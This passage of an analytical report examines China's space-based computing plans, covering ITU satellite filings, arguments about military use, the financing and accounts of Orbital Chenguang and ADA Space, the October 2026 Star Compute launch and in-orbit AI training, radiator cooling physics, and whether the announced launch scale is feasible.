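An operator that misses a deadline can keep part of its claim. At the 10 percent stage, the ITU cuts the constellation to ten times the number of satellites in orbit. The limit falls to twice the number in orbit at the 50 percent stage, and to the number in orbit at the final deadline. An operator with 1,000 satellites at the end of 2034 could therefore keep rights for 10,000. This gives operators a reason to file for more satellites than they expect to build.

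At least one Chinese filing concerns computing. ADA Space reports ITU rights for 3,156 satellites, which would be about 1.6 percent of the 203,000 if the total includes them. The purpose of most of the others is unclear because an ITU filing describes a satellite's radio signals, not its onboard computers. A communications constellation could later carry AI chips without a new filing if its orbits and signals stayed the same. The ITU's frequency rules don't cover laser links, but satellites that use them still need radio for control and backup.

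The 203,000 figure is therefore poor evidence of plans for orbital data centers and better evidence that China wants to keep its options open as SpaceX and others file for very large constellations.

### The stated civilian aims

Yu, the SASTIND official, named emergency response, marine observation, aviation and shipping, and polar expeditions as uses for space computing, according to *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services*. Most of these involve places with poor ground networks, where a satellite's wide coverage helps.

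The state broadcaster CGTN adds two longer-term purposes: a backup if networks on the ground fail, and computing for deep-space missions. A backup would be valuable after an earthquake, after an undersea cable is cut, or in a war. Much of the debate about military use concerns services like this, which have both civilian and military users.

### The argument about military use

Processing images in orbit would make China's observation satellites more useful for military targeting because they could report a ship's position sooner. If analysts on the ground need three hours to find a warship in satellite pictures, the ship, travelling at 30 knots, could by then be more than 160 kilometres away. A satellite that identified the ship itself could send the coordinates within seconds. The US Space Force already argues that China's observation satellites help the People's Liberation Army find aircraft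 carriers and other US forces.

Onboard processing also makes communications harder to disrupt. A set of coordinates takes up a few hundred bytes, so a satellite can send it over a slow radio signal designed to withstand jamming, while a full-size image needs a much faster link. Laser beams are narrow, so they are hard to intercept or jam. Ma and Zhou (2026) report in Xinhua that Zhao Ce listed better resistance to jamming among the benefits of space computing. He did not mention the military, and civilian operators also have to deal with interference.

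The five-year plan lists civilian and security goals together. The entry that supports general-purpose satellite computers also calls for research on "active space defense" and AI control of groups of spacecraft. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) connects the plan as a whole with the Chinese military's growing use of AI. Neither this argument nor the plan's wording shows that the armed forces have ordered an orbital data center.

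Several organizations in the field do have documented military connections or face US accusations of them:

- CASC builds ballistic missiles as well as space rockets, and the US Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company.
- The US Commerce Department restricted exports to BUPT in December 2020, citing weapons research for the Chinese military.
- The US Treasury sanctioned Spacety, which later built Chenguang-1, in January 2023. It accused the company of supplying radar images of Ukraine for the Russian mercenary force Wagner.
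- In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang, the operator of the Jilin-1 satellites, of supporting Houthi attacks on US interests. One Jilin-1 satellite carries Zhongke Tiansuan's Aurora 1000 computer.

The accusations against Spacety and Chang Guang concern satellite images, not computing in orbit. SASTIND's involvement is also weaker evidence of military involvement than its name suggests, because the agency oversees China's civilian space programme as well as its defence industry. There is no public evidence that the armed forces have used ADA Space's satellites, the Tiansuan constellation or Chenguang-1 in an operation.

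Military use of onboard processing is still a reasonable inference. Engineers can retrain software that finds fishing boats on different images so that it finds warships, and outsiders could not easily tell which version a satellite was running. The inference is weaker for gigawatt-scale centers, because finding a ship takes only a modest computer and a structure with square kilometres of solar panels would be an easy target in a war. A large center might help the military analyse data from many satellites at once, but computers at protected sites on the ground could do much of that work.

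Chang Guang denied the State Department's accusation, and China's foreign ministry has repeatedly objected to US sanctions on Chinese companies. Chinese officials say China uses space for peaceful purposes and opposes an arms race there. They are not known to have responded specifically to the claim that orbital data centers would serve the military.

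## Who is paying for it?

Shareholders, city investment funds and government customers have paid for most of the documented work so far. The largest reported sum is 57.7 billion yuan (about $8.4 billion) in credit lines from 12 banks to Orbital Chenguang, the startup behind Beijing's plan. SpaceNews reported the credit lines in April 2026, and the company is not known to have borrowed any of the money.

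### Orbital Chenguang's credit lines

The banks include the Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China and the Bank of Communications, according to China in Space. All three are state-controlled. The credit lines average about 4.8 billion yuan per bank.

A credit line lets a company borrow up to a limit, which the bank sets after examining the company. When the company needs money, for instance to build a group of satellites, it applies for a specific loan, and the bank checks the purpose, the collateral and the company's ability to repay. If the bank agrees, the two sign a loan contract and the bank pays out the money, often directly to the supplier when the sum is large. The company owes interest only on what it has drawn.

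The contracts are not public, so it is unclear how firmly the banks are bound. China in Space calls the credit lines "strategic". Chinese banks often use that word for framework agreements in which they state an intention to lend and decide on each loan later. Semafor describes the sum as financing commitments, but TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) gives a safer description, warning that the money is not immediately available to spend.

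Orbital Chenguang will probably borrow slowly, partly because of the interest. If it drew the full amount at, say, 3 percent, it would owe about 1.7 billion yuan a year in interest, roughly two and a half times ADA Space's 2025 revenue. No Chinese company is known to earn close to that much from computing in orbit, so the banks have little reason to release much of the money before the technology works.

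The credit lines are also far larger than the amount investors are putting into the sector. Chinese commercial space companies raised 12.79 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to *国星宇航闯关港交所* ("ADA Space seeks a Hong Kong listing") by ifeng Tech (2026), the technology desk of a Chinese news portal. That was 273 percent more than a year earlier, but less than a quarter of Orbital Chenguang's credit limit.

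Orbital Chenguang was to pay for its first test satellite with money from selling shares. China in Space lists eight investors in the funding round, including Haisong Capital, Cathay Capital, Inno Angel Fund and the investment arm of the brokerage 中信建投 (CSC Financial). The company did not disclose how much they paid.

### The credit lines per watt

Beijing's plan calls for centers of about one gigawatt each. Spread over one center, the credit lines come to

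$8,400,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 watts = $8.40 per watt.

The property company JLL forecast that data centers on the ground would cost a worldwide average of about $11.30 per watt in 2026, including the building, power supply and cooling. AI computers can add another $25 per watt. The credit lines would cover about three quarters of a one-gigawatt center on the ground without computers, or less than a quarter of one with AI computers. They might cover more in China, where construction is often cheaper. Spread over all 16 planned orbital centers, the credit lines come to about 53 cents per watt.

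The $8.40 is a borrowing limit divided by a target, not an estimate of what an orbital center would cost. Current satellite prices allow a rough estimate. On October 20, 2026, ADA Space had orders for 114 satellites worth 3.475 billion yuan, according to Southern Metropolis Daily, or about 30 million yuan ($4.5 million) per satellite. At that price, a satellite with Chenguang-1's maximum power of 6 kilowatts would cost about $740 per watt.

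At that price, $8.4 billion would buy about 1,900 satellites with a combined power of 11 megawatts. To get a gigawatt for the same money, Orbital Chenguang would have to cut the cost per watt by about 99 percent. Larger modules and mass production should help, but the average price per satellite in ADA Space's orders has fallen only slightly from about 33 million yuan in May. The two sets of orders may also include different models.

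### ADA Space's shareholders

ADA Space has published far more about its finances than the other companies in the field. Its listing application on HKEXnews shows ten rounds of share sales from 2018 to April 2026. These rounds total about 5.41 billion yuan, excluding sales between existing shareholders.

Almost two thirds of that came in the last round, in April 2026, when ADA Space raised 3.55 billion yuan at a valuation of 11.55 billion. Its first investors had valued it at 95 million. Orbital Chenguang's credit lines became public within weeks of the April round, but ADA Space's funding was equity rather than a loan it has to repay.

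When ADA Space filed the application in May, it had not used 4.23 billion yuan of its investors' money. It had therefore spent only about 1.18 billion yuan from investors in eight years, on satellites, research and the rest of its business. Customers and lenders paid for its other spending.

The largest single investor in April was Jiang Zhenlin, chairman of a listed manufacturing company, who put in 400 million yuan. Two funds run by the venture capital firm Sequoia China invested a total of 300 million, and Ye Guofu, founder of the retailer Miniso, invested 160 million. Solar panel makers also took part. A fund managed by a subsidiary of JinkoSolar put in 258 million yuan, though most of that fund's capital comes from outside investors, including Jiang. Trina Solar put in 50 million. Both companies could gain a new market if satellites need much more power.

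The stock market brought in much less. ADA Space raised HK$750 million in November 2026, about 660 million yuan at the exchange rate used in its application. It sold the shares at HK$24.90, the bottom of a range that went up to HK$33.20. The price was about 8 percent above what investors had paid in April, after adjusting for a share split. AsiaOne reported that small investors applied for 3.43 times the shares offered to them, and institutions for 1.79 times. Demand was adequate but weaker than the label "first space AI stock" might suggest.

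ADA Space (国星宇航) raised about HK$652 million from its listing after HK$98 million in costs, according to its allotment announcement (国星宇航, 2026). The company plans to spend 35.6 percent of this on research and 24.4 percent on a design and testing center in Shenzhen. The center will cost about 543 million yuan, so the listing will cover only about a quarter of it. Another 20 percent is for investments and acquisitions, and the rest is for loans and general expenses.

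### Revenue and losses

ADA Space's revenue has grown, but so have its losses. The figures for 2023 to 2025 in the summary of its application on HKEXnews come from the accountants' report:

| | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Revenue from AI computing satellites (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 507.5 | 139.3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 553.5 | 177.2 | 77.7 |
| 2025 | 702.7 | 255.9 | 224.8 |
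| First half of 2026 | 226 | 151 | 125 |

According to ifeng Tech, revenue in the first half of 2026 fell 6.3 percent from a year earlier, although the loss narrowed. Nearly three quarters of the 2025 loss came from share awards to staff and others, which use no cash, and from write-downs, mostly on old unpaid bills.

For years ADA Space earned most of its revenue by turning satellite images into three-dimensional models and selling them for city management, tourism and games. This business, which it calls satellite-based solutions, provided 91 percent of revenue in 2023 and 63 percent in 2025. Computing satellites became the largest source of revenue only in the first half of 2026, when they provided 55 percent.

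Building those satellites is not yet very profitable. In 2025 ADA Space made a gross profit of 17.1 million yuan on its computing satellites, before research and administrative costs. That was 7.6 percent of sales, down from 15.7 percent in 2024. The company blames the fall on the project to build its first flat, stackable satellites, which cost more than the customer had agreed to pay. It accepted the loss as an investment in a design that should make group launches cheaper.

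Rocket companies are losing money too. LandSpace, which launched the October satellites, lost almost 3.8 billion yuan in three years, and CAS Space, which launched Chenguang-1, lost about 2.5 billion, according to ifeng Tech. Their shareholders are in effect paying part of the cost of reaching orbit.

### Cities as investors and customers

City governments own shares in ADA Space through investment funds. Three funds from Taizhou, in Zhejiang Province, invested 170 million yuan in December 2024. Two funds backed almost entirely by Liangxi, a district of the city of Wuxi, invested 400 million yuan between 2024 and 2026. Funds belonging to Qingdao and to Chengdu's high-tech zone had invested earlier.

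Some of this public money went into what looks like a private stake. The investor Sheng Xitai controls 8.8 percent of ADA Space. His four funds paid about 640 million yuan for new shares, and roughly 90 percent of that came from public bodies in Liangxi and in Tai'an, a city in Shandong Province.

ifeng Tech includes many of the city funds in its account of the April 2026 round, but the application dates most of their investments to earlier rounds. The largest investors in April were private. Public funds thus helped carry the company through its early years, and private investors supplied most of the largest sums once it had 12 computing satellites in orbit.

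Local governments usually want factories and jobs in return. ADA Space opened a satellite center in Taizhou in February 2026, 14 months after the city's funds invested. ifeng Tech argues that the company's sites roughly match its list of public shareholders. Wuxi is an exception, since the application lists no main site there. In its prospectus, ADA Space gives depreciation of the Taizhou center as one reason it expects a larger loss in 2026.

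Governments and state-owned companies are also ADA Space's main customers, and they pay slowly. State-owned customers or state-led projects accounted for 73.1 percent of its unpaid bills in mid-2026. On average, ADA Space waits about 611 days, or 20 months, for payment. Its satellites are designed to last three to five years, so a satellite could be a third or more of the way through its life before ADA Space is paid for it. The average also includes the older mapping and modelling business, so satellite buyers may pay faster.

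Direct subsidies are harder to trace. In June 2025 China's industry ministry selected ADA Space's "zero-carbon space computing center" for a programme to strengthen computing technology, but the company does not mention a grant. Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang Province are not known to have published budgets for their space computing projects. Zhejiang Lab's spending on its constellation is also unknown, though as a public laboratory it presumably relies heavily on public funds.

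### Who buys the service?

Most of ADA Space's customers buy a satellite or a finished analysis, not computing time. Its accounts don't list income from computing in orbit separately. Some of that income may fall under satellite-based solutions, which include "spatial intelligence and computing services" along with city models and tourism projects. ifeng Tech judges that processing images in orbit already brings in money, that computing for other companies' satellites has only just begun, and that data centers in space are still far off.

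ADA Space's five largest customers provided 78 percent of its revenue in 2025 and 91.1 percent in the first half of 2026, when one customer alone provided 35.9 percent. Only 7.1 percent of its satellite customers came back. A customer who has just bought a satellite may not need another for years, which makes the low rate less alarming, but ADA Space still has to keep finding new buyers, more than a company that rents out computing time by the month would.

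ADA Space's order book has grown quickly. In May 2026 the company had 37 satellites on order for 1.23 billion yuan. By October 20 it had 114 on order, all computing satellites, worth almost five times its 2025 revenue. ifeng Tech calculates that customers ordered 77 in about five months. The number could be higher if the company had already removed some of the eight satellites launched on October 14 from the list. These orders are not income yet, and the 114 satellites are nearly twice the 60 that China's central planning agency is known to have approved for the company.

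The best-known potential user is Tencent, the Chinese internet company. In June 2026 it signed a strategic cooperation agreement with ADA Space that allows it to use the 12-satellite constellation, according to China in Space's *ADA Space Signs Strategic AI Agreement With Tencent*. The two companies want to work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They disclosed no price, minimum purchase or amount of computing time. Ownership could complicate sales, because ADA Space seems to have sold some or all of the 12 satellites to customers, who may want a share of any income.

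SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, ordered two satellites of its own in July for an undisclosed price. Its order is firmer evidence of demand than Tencent's agreement, because SenseTime has to pay for the satellites even if it hardly uses them.

There is also a foreign buyer, Oman Lens, which is buying a network of 20 computing satellites from the Chinese company STAR.VISION. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Space Ventures Accelerate Global Expansion with Record Satellite Export* (2026) calls the deal China's largest commercial satellite export contract so far. This is again a sale of satellites, and Oman Lens will need its own customers to earn the money back.

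Other users have paid little or nothing, as far as anyone has disclosed. eHangzhou reported that Zhejiang Lab has demonstrated its satellites on smart-city work and natural resource surveys, but the lab has not announced paying customers for either. BUPT has not announced paying customers for its computing cloud. Yusuan Xinghe in Guangzhou has received some advance payments for its image analysis.

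None of these providers is known to have published an hourly price for computing in orbit. The closest figure in ADA Space's application is the price of raw satellite images, which is 10 to 200 yuan per square kilometre. The company expects to spend less than 5 million yuan a year on these images, a small cost for a business of its size. A service that processes them in orbit will therefore have to attract customers more through speed than through savings on data.

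### Committed, raised, spent and earned

The table shows the known sums as of early December 2026. "Committed" includes credit lines and customer orders, so some of that money has not been received. Bailing Aerospace, the Shanghai startup working on a 100-kilowatt platform, has reportedly raised tens of millions of yuan, about one percent of ADA Space's total.

| Organization | Committed | Raised | Spent | Earned |
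|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital Chenguang | 57.7 billion yuan in credit lines | One equity round, sum unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ADA Space | 3.475 billion yuan in orders for 114 satellites | About 5.41 billion yuan before listing, then HK$750 million | About 1.18 billion yuan of investors' money by May 2026 | 702.7 million yuan in 2025; share from computing in orbit unknown |
| Bailing Aerospace | Unknown | Tens of millions of yuan | Unknown | Unknown |
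| STAR.VISION | Order for 20 satellites, value unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yusuan Xinghe | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Some advance payments, sum unknown |
| Zhejiang Lab's constellation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Beijing and Shanghai city projects | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

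## What did the October 2026 launch carry, and how does it connect to the rest?

A Zhuque-2E rocket launched ten satellites on October 14, 2026. ADA Space built eight, the first batch of Star Compute's second group. The private company Lanta Intelligent supplied the other two to test laser communication. Six weeks later, ADA Space reported that one of its satellites had trained an AI model in orbit and that its cooling system worked. It has not reported any results from the laser links. Zhejiang Lab is not known to have taken part.

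### The rocket and its cargo

The two-stage Zhuque-2E, which burns methane with liquid oxygen, lifted off at 7:40 p.m. Beijing time from LandSpace's own pad in the commercial zone of the Jiuquan Satellite Launch Center. It can carry six tonnes to low orbit or four tonnes to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km, according to Yicai Global's *China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space* (2026). Dawn-dusk orbits are sun-synchronous, so if the ten satellites went to about that height, they averaged at most 400 kg each. ADA Space is not known to have published their weight or altitude.

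LandSpace attached satellites to the sides of a square column inside the rocket's 4.2-metre-wide nose cone. The layout can also hold a stack of large flat satellites. Customers who share a rocket don't have to wait until they can fill one, but engineers have to fit satellites of different shapes and weights together and release them in an order that avoids collisions. Ma Haijing, who runs LandSpace's marketing, expects such shared launches to become routine, according to 第一财经's *29天两连发！朱雀二号改进型火箭“一箭十星”发射成功* (2026) ("Second launch in 29 days puts ten satellites in orbit").

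The October 2026 launch was the tenth flight of the Zhuque-2 family. Two of the first six flights failed: the debut in December 2022, as SpaceNews reported, and a Zhuque-2E flight in August 2025, listed in Space Launch Now's *4 x SatNet test satellites* (2025). Star Compute's first group of satellites flew on a state-built Long March 2D, so ADA Space accepted a rocket with a shorter flight record for the second group.

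The new satellites raised Star Compute's total computing power from 5 POPS to nearly 50, by ADA Space's count. Most of the increase comes from one satellite, Libra, which the company rates at 32 petaflops. Dongfang Tiansuan's six computers add about 2 petaflops each. Counting petaflops and POPS as equal, the sum is

5 + 32 + 6 × 2 = 49 POPS.

Libra therefore has almost two thirds of the constellation's computing power, and its failure would cut the total to about 17 POPS. Libra is not among the eight names ADA Space published at launch, so it is unclear which satellite it is.

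### Announced aims and reported results

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, tested the satellites in orbit, and ADA Space announced the first results on November 25, according to 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026) ("ADA Space announces third-party tests in orbit").

| Experiment | Aim announced in October | Result reported by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) in orbit | Training and inference completed with Qwen3-32B; one unbroken training run of 45 minutes 33 seconds |
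| Cooling | Test a 10-kilowatt-class liquid loop and very large fold-out radiators | Both operating normally |
| Laser links | Connect satellites with each other and with the ground | None |
| Joint operation | Work as one network with the first 12 satellites | None |

CAICT is independent of ADA Space but not of the government's effort to build the industry. It had also tested ADA Space's system for controlling robots from orbit, which passed all 19 tests in April 2026. CAICT's conclusion about the new satellites was only that Star Compute's technical approach was "initially feasible", according to ACN Newswire. ADA Space called the training run a world record in its own release.

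### Training a model in orbit

When a model is only answering questions, the computer makes one forward pass through the model's parameters for each token. During training, the computer also compares the model's output with the correct one and calculates the error, called the loss. It then works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the cycle many times.

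The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For a model with *N* parameters, the approximate totals are:

- inference: 2*N* operations per token
- training: 6*N* operations per token

Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token for inference and 192 billion for training. The difference in memory is larger. At eight bits per parameter, the finished model takes up 32 gigabytes. Training all of it usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes, because the computer also has to store corrections to the parameters and a running record of earlier corrections.

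Engineers can avoid most of this by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of added parameters. Jiemian News (2026) reports in *中国信通院发布国星宇航“星算”计划最新测试数据* ("CAICT releases new Star Compute test data") that AI tests in space had until now mostly involved inference or this lighter kind of training. Full training of a medium-sized or larger model would therefore be an advance.

ADA Space may not have done this. In its release, the company reports that Libra trained all the parameters of a model for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, but does not name the model. It reports the training of Qwen3-32B as a separate result, without specifying whether that training changed every parameter. The 45-minute run may have used a smaller model.

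Even at its full rated speed, Libra could have done only a small amount of training in that time. It would have performed

3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second × 2,733 seconds ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations,

enough to train Qwen3-32B on about 450 million tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Repeating that on Libra would take almost seven years, longer than the three to five years for which ADA Space designs its satellites. The real time would be longer still, since training rarely reaches even half of a computer's rated speed. A satellite like Libra is better suited to adapting an existing model to new data, such as images that other satellites have just taken.

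The loss fell steadily during the run, which suggests that the whole training cycle worked and that radiation did not seriously corrupt the calculations. This drop is weak evidence that the model became more useful, because the loss also falls when a model memorizes its training examples. ADA Space has not published the training data or the model's scores on new examples.

The company compares Libra's run with those of Google's prototype satellite, which carries Google's own AI chips. Heat limits that satellite to about 15 minutes per run, according to *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA* (Deng and Li, 2026). Libra ran three times as long, but the comparison covers only time, not the amount of computing. Training software can save its progress and resume after a pause, so an unbroken run matters more as a test of cooling than of training. Libra's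 run lasted less than half an orbit, which takes 95 to 105 minutes at the altitudes planned for Star Compute. The company has not explained why the run ended.

Libra also has far less computing power than the training satellites in ADA Space's plan. The finished constellation would have about 100,000 petaflops for inference and a million for training, according to 温 (2026), in *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用* ("ADA Space launches eight satellites"). Divided among the planned 2,400 inference satellites and 400 training satellites, those totals average about 42 and 2,500 petaflops per satellite. Libra is close to the inference average, but the average training satellite would have almost 80 times its computing power.

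### Laser links that let satellites share work

ADA Space plans links among the satellites and down to the ground. With laser links, one satellite could take pictures, a second with a faster computer could analyse them, and a third could send the result to a ground station within its view. This would let the smaller satellites use Libra's computer.

Training one model on several satellites would be much harder. In the simplest method, each satellite trains a copy of the model on different data, and the satellites then combine their corrections. For Qwen3-32B at 16 bits per parameter, one set of corrections is 64 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 gigabits per second, the top speed of the first group's links, would take about five seconds, and the satellites would have to do this after every training step. Libra also has no partner satellite with a similar computer, so it almost certainly trained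 alone.

The new satellites probably orbit in a different plane from the first 12, which would make the two groups harder to connect because the distance and direction between them would change constantly. At a height of 500 km, the Earth blocks the line of sight between two satellites once they are about 5,100 km apart. A link between the groups would therefore break and have to be set up again during each orbit, and the software would have to schedule jobs around the gaps.

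ADA Space finished five satellites of its third group at its Taizhou factory on November 13, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划03组卫星顺利下线* (2026) ("Third group of Star Compute satellites completed"), and plans to link them with the first two groups. Xinhua reported in October that the third group would launch in 2026, but it is not known to have launched by early December.

### Lanta's two test satellites

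Lanta's satellites, Guangchuan-03 and Guangchuan-04, test equipment for linking large constellations. They carry large-aperture laser terminals and a module that combines laser communication with routing, which lets a satellite choose a path for data meant for others and pass it on. They also carry new onboard processors and a new type of solar panel. Lanta is not known to have published any results from them.

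Their predecessors, Guangchuan-01 and 02, flew on the first Zhuque-2E in November 2024. They have since transmitted data by laser at 400 gigabits per second and tested a flexible solar panel that unrolls in orbit, according to 第一财经. Lanta also worked with China Mobile's research institute to use the pair to send data between satellites by laser and then to the ground by microwave, which still works when clouds block a laser.

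Lanta is probably the same company as Laser Starcom, or closely related to it. Laser Starcom supplied Chenguang-1's laser terminal and has also run a 400-gigabit link between two of its own satellites. If Lanta and Laser Starcom are the same company, one laser supplier connects the October flight with the largest Chinese design for an orbital data center.

The shared launch does not show that Lanta works with ADA Space. ADA Space has not named the supplier of the laser terminals on its own eight satellites, and neither company has announced a plan to connect the two sets of satellites.

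### Cooling ten kilowatts

ADA Space's cooling system consists mainly of a pumped liquid loop and large radiators that fold out after launch. The liquid picks up heat from the computer's chips and carries it to the radiators. If the liquid held as much heat as water and warmed by 10 °C, the pump would have to move about 14 litres a minute to carry 10 kilowatts. The loop has to run for years without leaking, including at the joints where the radiators unfold.

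By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates about 413 watts per square metre, so radiating 10 kilowatts takes about 24 square metres of surface. A flat panel that radiates from both faces needs an area of about 12 square metres.

That is the ideal case, because the radiator also absorbs heat. If it stands edge-on to the Sun and upright above the Earth at 500 km, each face absorbs roughly 60 watts per square metre of the Earth's infrared radiation. A face turned toward the Sun absorbs more. With a white or mirrored coating that absorbs 20 percent of sunlight, it takes in about 270 watts per square metre, almost two thirds of what it gives off at 300 K. Coatings also tend to darken with age and absorb more sunlight.

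A hotter radiator can be much smaller, since one at 350 K gives off 85 percent more heat per unit area than one at 300 K. The chips' temperature limits how hot the radiator can run, because heat flows from the chips to the radiator only if the chips are hotter.

| Conditions | Two-sided panel needed for 10 kW |
|---|---|
| 300 K, no absorbed heat | 12 m² |
| 300 K, edge-on to the Sun, with heat from the Earth | 14 m² |
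| 300 K, one face toward the Sun, with heat from the Earth | 23 m² |
| 350 K, edge-on to the Sun, with heat from the Earth | 7 m² |

In a dawn-dusk orbit, the satellite can keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun. It would need about 25 square metres of solar cells to generate the 10 kilowatts.

ADA Space reports that the liquid loop and radiators meet the requirements for running a 10-kilowatt computer continuously. It has not published the radiators' area, their temperature or how much power Libra used during the training run. If the computer did draw 10 kilowatts, it released about 27 million joules of heat in 45 minutes, enough to warm 400 kg of aluminium by roughly 76 °C. The satellite could hardly have stored that much heat, so the radiators must have removed most of it. If the computer used much less power, the run is weaker evidence that the cooling system meets those requirements.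 A run of several hours at a measured 10 kilowatts, with steady temperatures, would confirm that it does.

### The companies and public bodies behind the flight

ADA Space built the eight satellites and held a send-off ceremony for them in Taizhou on September 1, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026) ("First eight satellites of the second group to launch soon"). Taizhou's investment funds had bought shares in the company in 2024, a well-documented link between a city's money and satellites in orbit.

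Some of ADA Space's eight satellites have other owners or users. Xingshidai-44 is Dongfang Tiansuan's test satellite for its own Mingzhu constellation. Yusuan Xinghe, the Guangzhou company that sells image analysis, counts two satellites on the rocket as its own. They must be among ADA Space's eight, since the other two on the rocket belong to Lanta. Yusuan Xinghe's customers and ADA Space's investors may therefore depend on the same satellites.

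The companies have not named the chips in the satellites' computers. Libra's figures closely match those of Nvidia's DGX H100, an eight-chip server that is also rated at 32 petaflops in eight-bit arithmetic and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The match does not identify Libra's chips, because other combinations could reach the same total and the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's rating assumes sparsity, and the server's ordinary speed is half as high. If ADA Space rates Libra the same way, Libra's ordinary speed is 16 petaflops.

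Anyone can download and train Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, so its use on Libra does not show that Alibaba helped with the flight.

凤凰网科技's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026) ("ADA Space puts eight satellites into orbit") lists several satellites named after companies or organizations. One is named after the retailer Miniso, whose founder is an investor in ADA Space. Others are named after Bright Laser Technologies, which 3D-prints metal parts, and Tiantie Technology. Tiantie's satellite also has "vibration isolation" in its name, so the company may have supplied parts that protect the satellite from shaking. The names could also reflect sponsorship or a purchase, and only the Miniso connection is known to involve an investor.

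The state mostly provided permission, facilities and testing for the flight. China's central planning agency had approved 60 Star Compute satellites, leaving 40 to launch if the first 12 and the new eight all count toward that number. The armed forces run the Jiuquan launch center, though LandSpace used its own pad there. No government programme is known to have paid for the flight.

### Zhejiang Lab and the parts with no role

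Neither Xinhua nor Deng mentioned Zhejiang Lab in reporting the launch, and ADA Space describes all eight satellites as its independent work. The company describes the first 12 satellites the same way, though the lab was clearly involved in those, so the description does not rule out a contribution from the lab. But the lab is not known to have claimed any of the new satellites for its Three-Body constellation, so the constellation should still be counted as 12 satellites.

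The lab could become involved later, because ADA Space wants the new satellites to work with the first group, and the lab already has software for sharing work among that group. ADA Space has not announced whether the new satellites will use that software or a separate system.

Most of the other large programmes had no known part in the flight. It carried no satellites from Orbital Chenguang or the Astro-future Institute, which are behind Beijing's gigawatt plan, or from BUPT's Tiansuan constellation or Shanghai's Xingshu project. CASC launched the first group but not the second. CAS Space had put another AI computing satellite into orbit on September 20, which Yicai Global's *China’s CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026) calls S·AIDC-1. This is probably the English name of Chaozhisuan-1, which launched the same day.

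The documented ties are mainly commercial. A Chengdu company built satellites in Taizhou, installed computers from Shanghai, served a customer in Guangzhou and bought a launch from LandSpace, a Beijing rocket company. LandSpace also belongs to the new research institute in Beijing's E-Town, but the institute is not known to have contributed to the flight.

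## Can the plans be carried out at the scale announced?

ADA Space could plausibly have 100 computing satellites in orbit by 2028, but reaching 1,000 before 2030 would require annual launches equal to more than 40 percent of China's 2025 total. Beijing's gigawatt centers are much further off. They depend on heavy rockets that have not flown and on radiators that nobody has built at that size. At the launch prices Chinese companies hope for, the centers would also cost several times as much as data centers on the ground.

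### Launching 1,000 satellites

Star Compute had 20 satellites in orbit after the October 2026 launch. To reach 1,000 before 2030, ADA Space has to launch another 980 in the 38 months from November 2026 to December 2029. At eight per rocket, that takes

980 ÷ 8 ≈ 123 launches,

or 3.2 a month. If the company allows itself until the end of 2030, the rate falls to about 2.5 a month. Its first two launches for the programme were 17 months apart.

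A rate of 3.2 launches a month is 39 a year for one company. China as a whole made a record 92 launches in 2025, according to CGTN. In the first half of 2026 it made 44 and put 223 satellites into orbit, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026). ADA Space would have to launch about 310 satellites a year, roughly 70 percent of the country's annual total at its first-half 2026 pace.

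China's launch rate is rising, but more slowly than some in the industry expected. Yang Yiqiang, chairman of the rocket company CAS Space, projected about 140 launches for 2026, according to cislunarspace.cn's *China Achieves Record 92 Space Launches in 2025* (2026). There had been 70 by the end of September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026), so meeting the projection would have required another 70 in three months. ChinaTechNews attributes all 70 to the commercial sector, but 70 is more likely the national total, since about a third of the launches up to June were not commercial.

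ADA Space also has to compete for rockets with China's two big internet constellations, the national GW network and Shanghai's Thousand Sails, which need to launch thousands of satellites and rely heavily on private launch companies. Launch failures can also cause delays. Two of China's first six launches in 2026 failed (Smith, 2026, *Despite initial setbacks, Chinese spaceflight expected to see exciting 2026*), although all ten launches in September succeeded.

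Bigger batches would help most:

| Satellites per launch | Launches needed for 980 satellites | Launches per month to the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 123 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 62 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 31 | 0.8 |

The October satellites averaged at most about 400 kg each, so 32 of them would weigh up to 13 tonnes. That is far too much for a Zhuque-2E but a reasonable load for a larger rocket. ADA Space has also already developed flat satellites that stack. LandSpace wants its larger Zhuque-3 to be able to launch 20 times a year by 2027, according to CSIS's *A Match Made Under Heaven*. At 32 satellites per launch, ADA Space would need about ten of those launches a year.

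To keep up, the company's factories would have to finish about 26 satellites a month. At the average price in its current orders, 980 satellites would cost about 29 billion yuan, almost five times the total it has raised from investors, so customers would have to pay for most of them. China's planning agency is known to have approved only 60.

The satellites also need regular replacement because they are designed to last only three to five years. A constellation of 1,000 needs 200 to 333 replacements a year. The full 2,800 would need 560 to 933, which means 70 to 117 launches a year, at eight satellites per rocket, just to keep the number steady.

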